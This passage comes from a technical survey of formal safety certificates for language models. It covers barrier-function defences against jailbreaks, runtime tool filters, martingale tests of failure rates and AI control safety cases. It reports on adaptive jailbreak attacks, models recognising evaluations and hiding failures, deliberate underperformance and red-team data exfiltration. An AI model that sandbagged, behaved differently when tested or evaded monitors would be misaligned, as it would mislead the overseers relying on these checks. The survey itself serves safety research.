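Hu and colleagues' theorem requires a safe prediction for every reasonable next message, both now and one turn later. Because nobody can list all those messages, they assume that the attack programs supply the worst ones, so they have a learner but no verifier. The margins are also very thin. In one published example, where the limit was zero, the filter blocked a message that scored 0.0002 and accepted a replacement that scored −0.0009.

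Tran and colleagues train classifiers on a model's hidden states, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each token. When a state looks unsafe, their method makes the smallest change to it that satisfies the barrier condition. They label every token in a harmful answer "unsafe", including any harmless opening words. On a fixed set of attacks, average success fell to between 0% and 1.3% across four models. When the attacker adapted to the defence, success ranged from 1.6% on Llama 2 7B to 53% on Gemma 2 9B. The same theorem applies to both models, so it provides little evidence of how well either resists a determined attacker. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee covers hidden states and depends on the classifiers having learned the intended property.

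Stronger steering reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on the small model Qwen2 1.5B from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% in a test of over-refusal. Even the gentler setting lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 25% to 13%.

Singh and colleagues treat a network's depth as time, so a trajectory follows the tokens from the first layer to the last. The controller changes only the first token, and the theorem guarantees that the toxicity score stays a chosen distance from its limit. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a related result, that a toxicity classifier defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of a network's weights. This result shows only that a controller can nearly always move the score, which is much weaker than a general safety guarantee. Singh and colleagues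 say that their guarantees apply to their mathematical model and the score, and do not extend to a deployed language model, which has separate layers and picks its tokens at random.

### Several turns, and tools

A per-turn guarantee weakens quickly over a conversation. Liu and colleagues calculate that if each turn stays safe with probability at least 95% whatever the attacker does, the lower bound on the whole conversation staying safe falls to 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty. They also give a bound of β^k over k turns for "persistent" systems, in which each turn has probability at least β of ending safely and keeping most of its safety margin. They call this bound an improvement when β exceeds p, the worst-case probability that a turn ends safely. But β can't exceed p, because β counts only those safe turns that also keep most of their margin. Their other method, which groups similar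 conversations and bounds each group separately, doesn't have this flaw. The formal guarantee covers only attackers who make small edits to a reference message, such as changing five characters, so it excludes rephrasing.

Baheri and Wei describe an agent's situation by a few facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change, instead of scoring text. They use logs of earlier tasks to estimate how often each action leads to each new situation. A filter then forbids actions until the worst-case probability of harm is below a limit. The worst case is taken over every permitted choice and every set of transition probabilities consistent with the logs. This worst-case probability is itself a time-varying certificate. As with other runtime filters, the bound still holds if the developer replaces the model.

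Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system, using logs from a careful agent that had never done anything dangerous. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treated untried actions as maximally uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm. It forbade only 4.2% of situation-action combinations. With this filter, seven controllers, six of them built on small language models, caused no harm in 1,050 tasks. Without it, one of them had caused harm in 85% of its tasks.

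This is the strongest result in the table, but it covers only the harms the engineer wrote down. The engineer must also list every possible outcome of a tool call, and such a list can be incomplete, as it was for OpenAI's test environment. The chosen facts must capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the true probabilities can differ by up to η between histories with the same facts, the bound over T steps rises by as much as Tη/2. For the ten-step tasks, an η of 0.01 would add 5 percentage points, which is the whole risk budget. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can expose a bad choice of facts, but they say it can't certify that the facts are sufficient.

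*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) also defines harm by the outcomes of an agent's actions, such as collisions in simulated driving. Its monitor learns from these outcomes to predict which actions will end badly, and a fallback policy replaces those actions. The monitor is still a learned predictor, but it learns from observed outcomes rather than from a classifier's labels for the text that led to them.

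### Betting against a claimed failure rate

Ville's inequality can also test a claim about failures without a model of the system. Suppose a developer claims that an agent fails on at most one task in 1,000. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim on every task, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly one in 1,000. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls the sceptic's wealth a test supermartingale. If the claim is true, the wealth does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%.

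Let the sceptic suspect a true rate of one in 100. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. At the claimed rate the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1. Suppose the agent fails on tasks 40 and 90:

| After task | Event | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | No failures so far | £0.70 |
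| 40 | Failure | £7.03 |
| 89 | 49 more successes | £4.51 |
| 90 | Failure | £45.10 |

The wealth has passed £20, so the sceptic can reject the claim with a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. If the true rate is one in 100, rejecting the claim takes between 213 and 377 tasks on average.

The sceptic may check the results after every task and stop at any time. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) contrasts this with the ordinary p-value, which requires a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every task and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will raise false alarms far more often than 5% of the time.

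Betting can also provide evidence for safety. Suppose the claim under test is that the agent fails on at least one task in 1,000, and the gambler stakes everything on success each time. The gambler's wealth reaches £20 after 2,995 tasks without a failure, which is the 3/n rule, but a single failure leaves the gambler with nothing. A more cautious gambler, who bets as if the true failure rate were one in 10,000, needs 3,327 successes without a failure to reach £20, but can recover from a failure with about 2,557 more successes.

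Rejecting the claim that the rate is *always* at least one in 1,000 shows only that it was lower at some point. After any update to the model, a careful assessor would restart the test from £1.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the same tool to check a barrier certificate while the system is running. If a certificate B never rises on average, its current value divided by its starting value is a test supermartingale. Suppose B starts at 0.001 and the unsafe level is 1. If B ever reaches 0.02, it has grown twentyfold, which is evidence at the 5% level that the model of the system is wrong. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm while B is still far below the unsafe level.

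### What the bet needs

The bet depends on someone detecting the failures. If a monitor misses half of them, an agent that fails on two tasks in 1,000 will appear to meet a limit of one in 1,000. If the monitor misses the failures that the agent conceals, the bet provides no evidence about them.

The claimed rate must also hold on every task given everything that has happened before, not just on average. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) states its own test of risk this way. Suppose failures always come in pairs, because an attacker who finds a wording that works immediately uses it again. The long-run average can still be one in 1,000, but a pair of failures multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 100. The chance of a pair within the first 179 tasks, early enough to push the wealth past £20, is more than 8%, which exceeds the promised 5% limit on false alarms. The alarm is still useful to the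 operator, since the agent is more dangerous just after a failure than the developer claimed.

An evaluator can satisfy this condition by choosing test questions at random. *CELEUS* (2026) draws them at random from a fixed pool, so its guarantee needs no assumption about how the model's answers relate to each other. But the guarantee applies only to that pool, and a developer who wants to extend it to real use must argue that the pool resembles real use.

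### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use undermines that argument. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, while in the other 10% it fails as often as it does in real use. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on its failure rate in tests is 0.1%, but its failure rate in use could be 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in use. Ville's inequality still holds, but the limit derived from it applies only to the failure rate in tests.

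*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now out of date, and there is little reason to expect their successors to be worse at this. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it, but a safety case that relies on tests needs evidence that the model behaves the same way in real use.

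Betting on real tasks removes the problem of generalising from tests, though a model that can tell when someone is checking its work could still hide failures. It also means waiting for real failures, which is acceptable for small mistakes but not for catastrophes. A tool filter partly solves this second problem, because each forbidden action it blocks is a detected but harmless failure of the model. An operator can then bet on the rate of blocked actions instead.

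### Safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments for their safety into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the measures around the model would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model would behave well even though it could do harm.
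- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say that a safety case should contain safety objectives, arguments, evidence and a stated scope. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reported that safety cases had become prominent in the policies of leading developers and in international research agendas. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for example, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous levels of capability. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers who sign it to explain to regulators why the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither document requires a proof, and the evidence comes mostly from capability tests, red teams that try to defeat the safeguards,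 and monitoring.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example detailed enough to show where a certificate might fit. Its main claim is that an AI agent working inside a company won't smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence comes from a red team that builds models to attempt this in a copy of the working environment. The case depends on the red team having brought out the model's full ability, on the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the exercise, and on a cautious extrapolation from the exercise to real use.

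A certificate like Baheri and Wei's could support the claim about the safeguards. If the agent can send data only through a few tools, a filter could bound the probability that it sends a protected file, regardless of the model's goals. The developer would still have to show that the agent can't send data any other way. A martingale monitor could support the same claim by testing the people or programs that watch for leaks. The company could plant harmless imitation leaks at random moments in real work and bet against the claim that the watchers miss at most one in 20. The company knows about every planted leak, so it can record every miss.

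Neither method gives much support to the claim that the red team elicited the model's full ability. A martingale argument can show that a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, but a model that fails on purpose produces the same record as one that lacks the ability. Inability arguments in general have this weakness.

Trustworthiness is even harder to support. A barrier on hidden states only bounds a classifier's score, and a clean test record is weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. Deference is somewhere in between. A developer can bet against an AI adviser's claimed accuracy on questions whose answers later become known, but the answer to whether a much more capable model is safe may not become known.
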